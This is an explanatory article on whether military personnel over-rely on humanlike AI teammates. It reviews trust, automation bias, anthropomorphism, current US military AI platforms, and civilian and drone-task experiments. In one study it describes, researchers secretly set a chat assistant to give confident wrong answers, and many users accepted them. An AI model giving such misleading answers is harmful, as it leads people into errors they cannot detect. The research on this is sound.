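# Deference to Humanlike AI in Military Teams

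## What is a humanlike AI teammate, and why might soldiers defer to it?

A humanlike AI teammate is a robot or software that works with people on a shared task and has features that lead them to treat it somewhat like a colleague, such as a voice, a name, a job title, or the ability to hold a conversation. Armed forces now give such systems, mostly chat assistants, to soldiers and headquarters staff, and the US military alone has more than a million users. Researchers worry that military personnel will follow a machine's advice when they should question it, and that humanlike features make this more likely. They first argued this by analogy from research on civilians, and only a few experiments have tested it on soldiers or cadets.

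Suppose an intelligence analyst in a brigade headquarters is watching video from a drone. A truck with a long covered load has stopped beside a farm building, and she takes it for a civilian fuel tanker. She types this into a chat assistant. Within seconds it replies, in courteous full sentences, that her reading is understandable but that the wheel spacing and heat signature fit a missile launcher better. The truck may drive off at any moment, and the commander wants an answer in four minutes on whether to strike or hold.

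The assistant is a decision-support system, software that gives assessments or recommendations which a person may accept or reject. If the headquarters presents it as a partner and not only as equipment, the analyst and the assistant form a human-machine team. Humanlike cues are the features that make the assistant seem like a person. Here the only cues are that it converses and that its reply takes up what the analyst typed, but elsewhere they may include a face, a voice, a name or a rank. Such cues encourage anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as intentions, feelings or understanding to something that is not human. Cues and anthropomorphism can each occur without the other. People ascribe moods to an office printer that has no humanlike cues, and many users chat with an assistant all day without believing it has an inner life.

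### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude of expecting the machine to help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. An analyst who thinks poorly of the assistant may still follow it and report a launcher because she has only four minutes and no time to do anything else. Another who thinks highly of it may stick with "tanker" because she has seen the same truck twice this week.

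Deference is narrower than reliance. The analyst defers if she accepts the machine's judgment over her own because of its supposed competence or standing, without checking the matter herself. If she rewinds the video, measures the wheel spacing and concludes that the truck is a launcher after all, she has changed her mind because of the evidence and has not deferred, though the log entry would look the same.

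This makes deference hard to measure. Experimenters often report a switch rate, the share of cases in which a person changes an initial answer after the adviser disagrees. If the analyst gets advice on 200 vehicles, the advice contradicts her on 100 of them, and she changes 30 of those answers, her switch rate is 30 percent. A study that divides by all 200 cases would report 15 percent for the same behavior. Neither figure measures whether she rechecked the video.

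Now suppose she was right and the truck is a tanker. If she reports a launcher because of the assistant's reply and the commander orders the strike, she has made an error of commission, because she acted on wrong advice. She makes an error of omission if a minibus pulls in behind the farm building during those four minutes, the assistant doesn't mention it, and she misses it too because she has come to depend on the assistant for alerts. Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output, covers both kinds of error.

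Soldiers can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgment. If the truck really is a launcher and the analyst doesn't believe the chatbot's identification, the launcher survives to fire that night, so less reliance is not automatically safer. The aim should be calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the machine is on the task at hand. If an assistant is excellent at identifying tanks but poor at identifying farm vehicles, the analyst should trust it more on tanks.

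If three colleagues in the room have already accepted "launcher", she may go along because she thinks they know better (informational conformity) or because she does not want to be the person who held up the strike (normative conformity). It is far from clear that a machine could exert normative pressure, since it is hard for people to fear disapproval from something they don't believe can disapprove.

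### Why people see a mind in a machine

In the analyst's case, only text suggests a person, so why would anyone anthropomorphise the assistant? Writers on military AI have borrowed an explanation from psychology. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three determinants to explain why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others.

One cause of anthropomorphism is "elicited agent knowledge". People know much more about humans than about anything else that seems to act, so that knowledge comes to mind first. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reviewed evidence that young children anthropomorphise animals freely and do so less as they learn about animals. Knowledge about humans also comes to mind more readily when something looks or moves like a person. Fluent conversation presumably has the same effect, since until recently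 only people could do it.

Another is "effectance motivation", the wish to deal competently with one's surroundings, and so to understand, predict and control them. A thing's behaviour is easier to make sense of if one supposes that it wants something. In four studies, the first of them about unpredictable computers, Waytz and colleagues found that people anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when it seemed more uncertain or unpredictable. In a fifth, people did so more when they had an incentive to predict the agent's behaviour accurately. A sixth found that anthropomorphising a thing made it appear more predictable and understandable. If the analyst feels that she understands why the assistant answered as it did, even when she doesn't, she has one less reason to wind back the video and check. The study did not measure checking of that kind.

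The last determinant is "sociality motivation", the wish for company. Chronically lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphise pets and gadgets, and people made to feel lonely in experiments described their pets as more humanlike.

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, applied this account to soldiers in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023). He expects the tendency to be strongest where troops can see features that justify a comparison with humans, where survival depends on the team's cohesion, and where people feel threatened or alone. He particularly emphasizes the opacity of machine learning and soldiers' strong incentive to work well with it.

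The three factors do not apply equally well on the battlefield. Effectance, the wish to understand a thing, applies best, because an opaque system and serious consequences for misjudging it are close to the two conditions that Waytz and colleagues created in the laboratory. Human knowledge could make soldiers more or less likely to see a system as humanlike. Waytz and colleagues concede that people trying to understand a thing may not treat it as human if another concept fits it better, and an operator who has learned that a classifier confuses tankers with launchers in low sun has such a concept. The wish for company looks like the weakest of the three. A soldier in a close platoon may have more company than most civilians, though a drone crew on its fourth night shift may not. These are inferences from studies of pets, gadgets and computers, none of which involved people under fire.

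Anthropomorphism can also be useful. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) argue in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* that soldiers and autonomous machines must coordinate fast, with little mental effort to spare, and that soldiers can anticipate a machine by interpreting its movements in terms of goals and intentions. They think suppressing this tendency entirely would be neither possible nor convenient. They also distinguish trust from "tolerance", which is how easily people transfer to technology the authority and responsibility for decisions that only humans used to make. Tolerance in this sense is close to deference. They judged in 2021 that empirical work on how military personnel experience such machines had only just begun.

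The three-factor account explains why an analyst might treat the assistant as if it had a mind. But people can attribute a mind to something without considering it an expert, as they do when they believe a dog has wishes but don't ask it to identify trucks. It therefore takes a further argument to explain why the analyst would think the assistant knows better and decide to defer to it.

### How humanlike are the systems in use?

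Robots with a face and a voice are the most humanlike machines in this field, but soldiers and cadets encounter them mainly in training laboratories. The AI that American troops use day to day in late 2026 is software, and language is the only humanlike cue in most of it.

GenAI.mil, which gives military personnel access to commercial chat models, is the platform with the widest reach. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By then the platform had more than 1.7 million unique users out of a workforce of over 3 million, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial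 AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. That count doesn't measure how often people use the platform or what they use it for.

Most of the announced uses are clerical. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil, the military version of OpenAI's assistant, is for unclassified document work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Some uses are closer to combat. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, and that some of them give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). An agent performs tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search (Defense One, 2026). Personnel can also build custom assistants without writing code and share them with their teams, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*.

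The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says readers can use three chatbots to get "a first, second and third opinion". This passing phrase presents the software as a panel of advisers. It may also overstate the benefit of consulting all three, since models trained on overlapping text can make the same mistakes, and users may read too much into their agreement.

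Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is much closer to the commander's decision. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* adds that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. First uses include predictive targeting, with people supervising, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Neither account mentions a voice or a persona. The worry about deference still applies, because commanders can have the authority to reject a finished option but lack the time or a reason to do so.

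Maven Smart System, the best-known targeting software, is even less humanlike. Palantir built it to combine intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and Stanley counts over 50,000 users. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands under an agreement of 1 October. US officials say it played a large part in the 2026 strikes on Iran. In these descriptions, it consists of data feeds, screens and workflows. If Maven's operators rely on it too heavily, other explanations are worth considering before anthropomorphism.

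In 2021 Cappuccio and colleagues described the "Loyal Wingman" project, in which Boeing was developing a combat drone with the American and Australian air forces to fly in formation with crewed F-35s and protect them. Such an aircraft has no face and doesn't need to talk, so the pilot has to infer what it will do from how it moves.

Organisations can supply humanlike cues that the software lacks. The US Army's cyber command is building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls an "agent workforce". MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes agents in the roles of exploitation analyst and data engineer, and a plan that maps out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The machine teams "check in" with the human team every day, and Eubank speaks of watching agents "learn and grow". For now, his staff check all the agents'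 work. The job titles and daily meeting come from the command, and they can lead people to think of the agents as colleagues even when the screen shows only text.

The analyst's scene goes slightly beyond what has been made public. In the scene, a conversational assistant is involved in identifying a target. In the announcements, conversational assistants are mostly for unclassified work, and targeting is mostly done on systems that look like maps. The two are most likely to be combined in Agent Network.

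### Johnson's hypothesis

Johnson's article of 2023 supplies the argument that leads from seeing a mind to handing over judgment. Designers build humanlike cues into machines so that people will accept them and cooperate with them. Soldiers under pressure anthropomorphise the result. They then "conflate a technological capacity for accuracy and speed with tactical competency", and so judge the machine responsible and trustworthy. Believing it more capable than it is, they put in less effort themselves, which psychologists call social loafing when it happens among people in a group. Johnson expects this in target acquisition, intelligence gathering and the assessment of a battlefield situation. In the end they may treat statistical output as the equal of human judgment and give up control over decisions that ought to be theirs. (He applies the term "automation bias" to the exaggerated belief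 in the machine's ability, where stricter usage keeps it for the errors that follow. He also argues that the same psychology may dehumanise the enemy, which is a separate claim.)

The step from speed to competence is the most persuasive part, as a 2025 planning test at Nellis Air Force Base illustrates. According to War on the Rocks, an American national-security magazine, an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of its solutions viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. "Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the composition of the force, so a viable plan could still rest on a bad guess about the enemy. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, the trial lasted two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to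 finish. A commander who hears only the two percentages could easily conclude that the machine is the better tactician.

The same article warns that officers will trust polished output that they did not build and cannot easily check. That could happen with any fast machine whose output looks good, even one with no humanlike cues. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024) restates the argument for chatbots and digital assistants. Its example of complacency is drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. Anti-lock brakes have no humanlike cues either. The example supports the view that people become less careful when equipment seems to protect them, but it leaves open whether the appearance of a mind adds to the effect.

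The hypothesis claims that soldiers over-rely on machines that are fast and usually right, and that humanlike cues make them do so more. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. To test the second, an experimenter would have to give soldiers the same advice with and without the cues, make some of it wrong, and see whether the cues lead them to switch to the advice more often or check it less.

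Johnson did not claim to have such evidence. He called much of his discussion "necessarily conceptual and speculative" and said he drew mainly on computer and behavioural science from non-military settings because few unclassified military studies existed. He described the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour and accidents as "anecdotal" and said it did not justify a ban on humanlike design. He asked for studies of how common anthropomorphism is in military teams and whether some groups within the armed forces are more prone to it.

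## When do people outside the military follow a machine's advice?

Civilians often follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, but they also ignore advice that would have helped them. Researchers have found both patterns, mostly in students, online volunteers and medical staff, on tasks including puzzles, forecasts, prescriptions and a staged fire. Whether following the advice does harm depends on how accurate the machine and the person are, and above all on whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

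### The standard experiment

Much of this research uses what psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question alone, receives advice, then answers again. The first answer lets the experimenter tell whether a participant who ends up agreeing with the machine changed her mind or thought so from the start. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the source by giving everyone the same advice but telling half that it comes from an algorithm and half that it comes from people.

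When participants choose between categories, such as tanker or launcher, researchers can report the switch rate. When the answer is a number, they usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the analyst estimates from a drone image that 40 vehicles are parked in a wood, and the assistant estimates 60. If she changes her estimate to 45, it has moved 5/20 of the way to the assistant's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had changed to 60. If the assistant had also estimated 40, the denominator (the difference between their initial estimates) would be zero and the weight of advice would be undefined, even though the agreement might well have made her more certain.

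The same average weight of advice can result from different behavior. In a group with an average of 0.5, everyone may have moved halfway toward the machine's answer, or half may have adopted it outright while the other half ignored it. Neither the weight of advice nor the switch rate measures whether people were right to change their answers.

### What following advice does to accuracy

In a two-choice task, it is easy to work out what following does to accuracy. Let h be the share of cases that the human gets right alone, m the share that the machine gets right, and s the switch rate when they disagree. If they disagree and there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, so every switch either repairs a mistake or creates one. If she switches equally often when she was right and when she was wrong, then

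final accuracy = h + s(m − h)

This holds because the share of cases where only the machine is right exceeds the share where only the human is right by m − h.

Suppose the analyst identifies 80 percent of vehicles correctly on her own and switches to the machine's answer in 70 percent of disagreements. With a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, her accuracy rises to 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.87. With a machine that is right 60 percent of the time, it falls to 0.80 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.66. Her switch rate is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from that rate alone whether she relies on the machine too much.

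She may be able to do better than switch blindly. If she and the 60 percent machine judge 1,000 vehicles and their errors are independent, she alone is right about 320 (800 × 0.4) and the machine alone is right about 120 (200 × 0.6). If a second look at the video gives her some idea of who is right, she might switch in 30 percent of the disagreements in which she was right and 90 percent of those in which she was wrong. She would then spoil 96 correct answers and repair 108 wrong ones, which would raise her accuracy slightly, from 0.8 to 0.812, even though the machine is much less accurate than she is.

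Her overall switch rate in this example is 46 percent (204 of 440 disagreements). Someone who switched at that rate but couldn't tell good advice from bad would get about 71 percent of answers right. Her result therefore depends on how well she can tell them apart, and how much of that skill she needs depends on the machine's accuracy. With a machine that is right 60 percent of the time, her switch rate must be about 2.7 times as high when she is wrong as when she is right for her to break even. With one that is right 90 percent of the time, she would gain even by switching every time, because the machine is right in 69 percent of their disagreements.

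The 81 percent figure generously assumes that her errors and the machine's are independent. If the same tarpaulin fools both of them, they agree on the wrong answer and nothing prompts her to look again. In the worst case, the 60 percent machine is wrong about every vehicle that she gets wrong. Her first answer is then right whenever they disagree, so the same switching habits bring her accuracy down to 74 percent.

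### Do people prefer algorithms or reject them?

The best-known result showing reluctance to rely on algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether to tie their incentives to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a human. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

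*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments that seem to show the opposite. Lay people made numerical estimates about an image and forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. They followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

But Logg and colleagues found that this preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice the analyst faces. Professionals who forecast regularly also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) likewise notes, in its review of earlier work, that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts. Results from lay people may therefore overstate how readily a trained analyst would defer to a machine. Her resistance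 could still reduce her accuracy, as it did for the professionals in Logg's experiment.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Researchers who study automation have focused more on machines that usually work but sometimes fail. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. They missed events that the aid did not announce (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Students without the aid did better on these events. *Black Box Warning*, an article about medical chatbots, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that people put less effort into finding other evidence and thinking through the evidence they have when automated cues are present.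 This is close to deference because people are not checking the machine's advice.

Many of the later examples come from medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested people who used software that warns of prescribing errors. They missed errors that the software did not flag and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. But correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would also have done harm. In another study, which *Black Box Warning* summarises, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias while using a state-of-the-art language model.

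People may follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a famous experiment in which Paul Robinette and his colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The experimenters then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). In further trials, the robot made obvious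 errors during the emergency itself. Participants then began to question it, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered: participants may have known they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The last seems quite likely, since the experimenters had asked them at the start to follow it.

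The same team had found the opposite a year earlier. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), Robinette, Wagner and Howard had online workers find their way out of a simulated office maze twice against the clock, with the option of a robot guide each time. After a robot guided them badly, 53 percent reported trusting it less, and most of those people declined to use it again. One difference is that the maze players had seen the robot fail at the task they were choosing it for, while the volunteers in the building had seen it fail on a harmless errand. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot in the building became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency.

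In other evacuation studies, a much smaller share of people followed the robot. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another team's simulated evacuation in which a robot got about 12 percent of evacuees to follow it. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants in a simulation could follow the robot or groups of people running to a different exit, and most followed the people. Robinette's volunteers had no crowd to follow. Wagner, who worked on the original experiment, also warns that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over to a real emergency.

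The most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a paper from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. It reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, some in a university laboratory and some online. Everyone answered seven questions, each with a quick, tempting and wrong answer. In the best-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to an assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation.

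In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8 percent of the questions right. People with it got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the assistant adopted its wrong answers 73.2 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

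The figure of roughly three in four counts only the cases in which people opened the chat, and in the first experiment they opened it for about half of the questions. Across all the questions for which the assistant had a wrong answer ready, people followed it on about 42 percent. Neither figure shows how often the advice changed people's answers, because participants gave no first answer. Some would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway, as people without the assistant often got these questions wrong. A better measure of the harm is the drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, a reduction of nearly a third.

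The assistant also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77 percent with it and 65 percent without it, and was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. The same may be true of clinicians. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports a study of difficult eye cases in which conversational AI raised clinicians' confidence even when it had led them to change a correct answer to an incorrect one.

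*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cognitive surrender as an especially consequential form of the reliance that humanlike cues may encourage. The Wharton experiments alone can't show that such cues encourage it, because they did not vary how humanlike the assistant was, and people might have copied the same answers without any humanlike cues.

### Conditions that raise or lower following

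**Uncertainty.** *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a review which reports that automation bias is particularly pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases. This is a problem because a machine may also be least reliable in rare cases, if it has learned from few examples of them.

**Time pressure.** The same review names time pressure as a cause, but the Wharton evidence is less clear. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question and the others had no limit. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, time pressure did make people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to override it correctly, though the estimate was very imprecise. People who rejected the advice under time pressure were also more likely to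 end up with another wrong answer. An analyst with four minutes may doubt that the truck is a launcher but not have time to find out what it is.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when they are doing several tasks at once and are at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also lists fatigue and complexity as factors. But the prescribing experiment found no effect of task complexity or interruptions, although its researchers had expected one. Workload is therefore not a settled cause for every task.

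*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people also catch fewer errors when a system has been generally reliable. Relying on such a system is sensible up to a point. If a machine identifies 98 percent of vehicles correctly and an analyst 80 percent, with independent errors, they will disagree about 212 vehicles in 1,000, and the analyst will be right about 16 of those. Few people would keep checking for long at that rate. But the machine's record may no longer apply when conditions change. A machine-learning system can go on giving confident answers about inputs unlike those it learned from, such as vehicles whose camouflage the enemy has changed.

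People who doubt themselves seem likely to follow a machine's advice more often. The reluctance of Logg's professionals fits this, but their expertise doesn't establish that they were confident. Shaw and Nave measured confidence only after people had answered. They found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so in the first experiment, but not in the second.

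People are less likely to follow a machine's advice after they have seen it err, as Dietvorst and colleagues found. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also lists subjective or emotional tasks and high-risk decisions among the factors that make people reluctant to rely on algorithms. Identifying a truck and judging whether a crowd is hostile are both high-risk, but only the second is very subjective.

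Incentives and feedback together made people better at telling good advice from bad. In the third Wharton experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and accepted correct advice slightly more often. They still followed wrong advice in more than half of the cases in which they consulted the assistant. The experiment does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and intelligence analysts seldom get feedback that quickly.

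A person may also know things that the machine doesn't. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that decision-makers with private information weigh AI advice naively. The analyst who has seen the same truck twice this week has such information, and she needs to consider whether the assistant's answer already accounts for it.

### How aversion and over-reliance can both be true

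Algorithm aversion and over-reliance are mistakes about different cases, so a person can make both in the same session. Participants in the first Wharton experiment consulted the assistant too little, but relied on it too much once they had asked. They got 29 percent of the questions wrong even when the assistant had the correct answer ready. Few of these errors came from people who read the correct answer and rejected it, which happened on about 4 percent of these questions. Nearly all the rest came from people who never opened the chat.

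Some military software gives advice without being asked. The Wharton participants were too reluctant to ask for advice and too trusting once they had it. A system that puts finished options on a commander's screen removes the first problem but leaves the second. That is an inference from how people solved puzzles, and commanders may well examine unrequested advice more critically than advice they have asked for.

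Whether people find out about errors probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Dietvorst's participants watched the algorithm make mistakes. In the first two Wharton experiments, nobody told participants which answers were wrong, so mistakes they didn't notice couldn't put them off. If the same holds in war, soldiers will probably abandon a drone that visibly crashes sooner than a classifier whose errors come to light weeks later or never.

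People may also be more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when the decision affects someone else. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a suggestion that Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people, while much of the research on aversion studied decisions that people made for themselves. If this conjecture is right, military targeting is closer to the situation in which people welcome algorithms.

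Finally, people differ in how much they rely on a machine's advice. In the second Wharton experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the assistant once or never, and their accuracy did not depend on whether it was right. The other 315 consulted it at least twice and, without a time limit, got 80.0 percent of the questions right when the assistant was correct and 20.4 percent when it was wrong. Averaging the two groups would suggest a moderate reliance that few participants showed. A headquarters could have the same mixture among its analysts, and a commander reading their reports might not know which kind of analyst had written each one.

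## Does a more humanlike machine get more deference?

A more humanlike machine gets slightly more deference in some experiments and no more in others. In the experiment closest to a military decision, civilians reversed about two thirds of their identifications when a machine disagreed with them. Making the machine talk and react to their choices raised that share by only about three percentage points. Other experiments suggest people respond mainly to how competent they think the machine is. Most participants were students or online volunteers, and their tasks were short.

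### Which cues make a machine humanlike?

Researchers use "humanlike" to mean at least five things. Appearance means having a face or body, and physical presence means being in the room rather than on a screen. A machine can have a voice without either, as a car's navigation system does. Responsive conversation means that the machine's replies respond to what the user has just said or done. The fifth is the user's belief that the machine has a mind, which is a fact about the user rather than the machine.

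Many experimenters change several of these cues at once. If a robot with a face, a voice and a friendly manner gets more deference than a plain screen, nobody can tell which feature was responsible, and an army deciding whether to give its software a voice learns little. Researchers can see what each cue adds by varying them separately. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), for example, tested all eight combinations of a chatbot's picture (a computer image or a photograph of a person), name ("bot#156" or "David") and writing style (detached and procedural, or with small talk).

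Conversation seems to be the cue users notice most. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 68 percent found it somewhat or completely humanlike. Asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, about a third of participants mentioned how the conversation flowed, a quarter mentioned whether it understood their point of view, and slightly fewer mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul. Yet 75 percent had rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked about it, so questionnaires may exaggerate how often people think about machine minds.

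### A drone task with random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked civilians to decide whether to fire missiles in a simulated drone mission. The first experiment had 135 participants, all undergraduates. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four photographs carried a checkmark for enemies, and four carried a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to decide which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

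A humanoid robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. They did not know that it couldn't process the images, or that it would disagree with them in half of the rounds whether they were right or wrong. Participants then identified the target again, the robot restated its agreement or disagreement, and the participants chose to fire or withdraw. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation left by a drone strike.

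Participants reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed and kept 98.8 percent when it agreed. Their first identifications were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds the loss was about half as large, since people hardly ever changed their answer when the robot agreed. In 61.9 percent of disagreements, their decision about whether to fire also went against their first identification. They gave up "enemy" more readily than "civilian", so the robot dissuaded them from a strike more easily than it persuaded them to make one.

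This experiment tested the effect of physical presence. About half of the participants sat two metres from a life-sized robot, and the others saw the same robot projected at the same height. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues that gave some reason to expect a difference. In it, people were more likely to follow a robot's odd request, such as throwing books in the trash, when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. In the drone task, presence made no difference to how often people reversed, although they rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent.

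The second experiment tested appearance and responsive speech. It put 423 American adults through the same task online with one of three machines.

| Machine | Humanlike body | Spoken reactions to the user's choices | Identifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Yes | Yes | 67.9% |
| Talking device with cameras | No | Yes | 68.9% |
| The same device with a text box | No | No | 65.1% |

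The humanoid's face and gestures didn't make people defer to it more than to the talking device. If any cue mattered, it was the spoken reactions, such as "I'm glad we agree". Even so, the gap between the humanoid and the text box was 2.8 percentage points, or about one extra reversal for every six people, since each person faced six disagreements. Holbrook and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of the cues and rightly point out that even a small effect could matter over many life-and-death decisions. But the percentages alone don't establish an effect. The gap would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, even if every disagreement counted as an independent observation, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

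The text-box device also had humanlike cues. It explained the task aloud before it stopped speaking, and participants rated its humanlikeness 2.30 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for the humanoid. The experiment therefore compared machines that people saw as moderately humanlike with one they saw as slightly less so. A machine with no humanlike cues might have had less influence.

The reported statistics are also inconsistent. In the regression table, humanlike cues have a negative effect on reversals, but the percentages show a small positive one. The cause may be the way the software coded the categories. In the first experiment, the percentages imply that people reversed about 53 percent of their correct identifications and 72 percent of their incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the second, the implied figures are about 70 percent and 62 percent, although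 Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to reverse when they had been right. Both sets of figures assume that first answers were about as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as in the others. The percentages are the better guide to how often people reversed, which was most of the time with every machine, but a difference of three points is too small to be strong evidence that humanlike cues increase reversals.

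### Why did people give way so often?

In the second experiment, participants rated the machine's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who saw a larger gap in the machine's favour reversed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people did so at least partly because they trusted the machine's competence. However, the researchers collected the ratings after the task, and someone who had just given way four times out of six might rate the machine highly to make sense of her own behaviour.

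Switching was partly reasonable given what participants believed, although they were wrong to think the machine was any good. Suppose a participant thinks that she is right 60 percent of the time and the machine 80 percent, with independent errors. With only two possible answers, she would expect the machine to be right in 73 percent of their disagreements, so it would make sense to follow it every time.

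Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred that the machine was faulty, since it said it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But this would have been hard to infer. A person who is right 55 percent of the time will disagree with a machine that is right 95 percent of the time in 46 percent of cases, so a participant who felt she was nearly guessing had reason to expect frequent disagreement even from an excellent machine. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they had no other way to judge the machine's accuracy.

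The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison. An unsure person may well reverse an answer when a confident stranger disagrees, so the two-thirds figure can't show that people defer more to machines than to other people.

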